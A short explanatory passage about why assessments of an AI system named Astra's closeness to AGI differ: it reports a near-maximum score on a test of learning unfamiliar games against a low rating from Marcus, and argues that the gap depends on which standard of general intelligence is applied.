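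The disagreement about Astra is over what remains to be done. Astra scores near the maximum on a test of learning unfamiliar games, while Marcus gives it one or two points out of ten. Both results can be correct, because a player can master a game within an hour without being able to write a prize-winning book or remember the game next week. On the evidence so far, Astra is closest to AGI if the standard is an ordinary person doing self-contained tasks on a computer, and much further away if the standard includes learning on the job for months or everything the most gifted humans have done.
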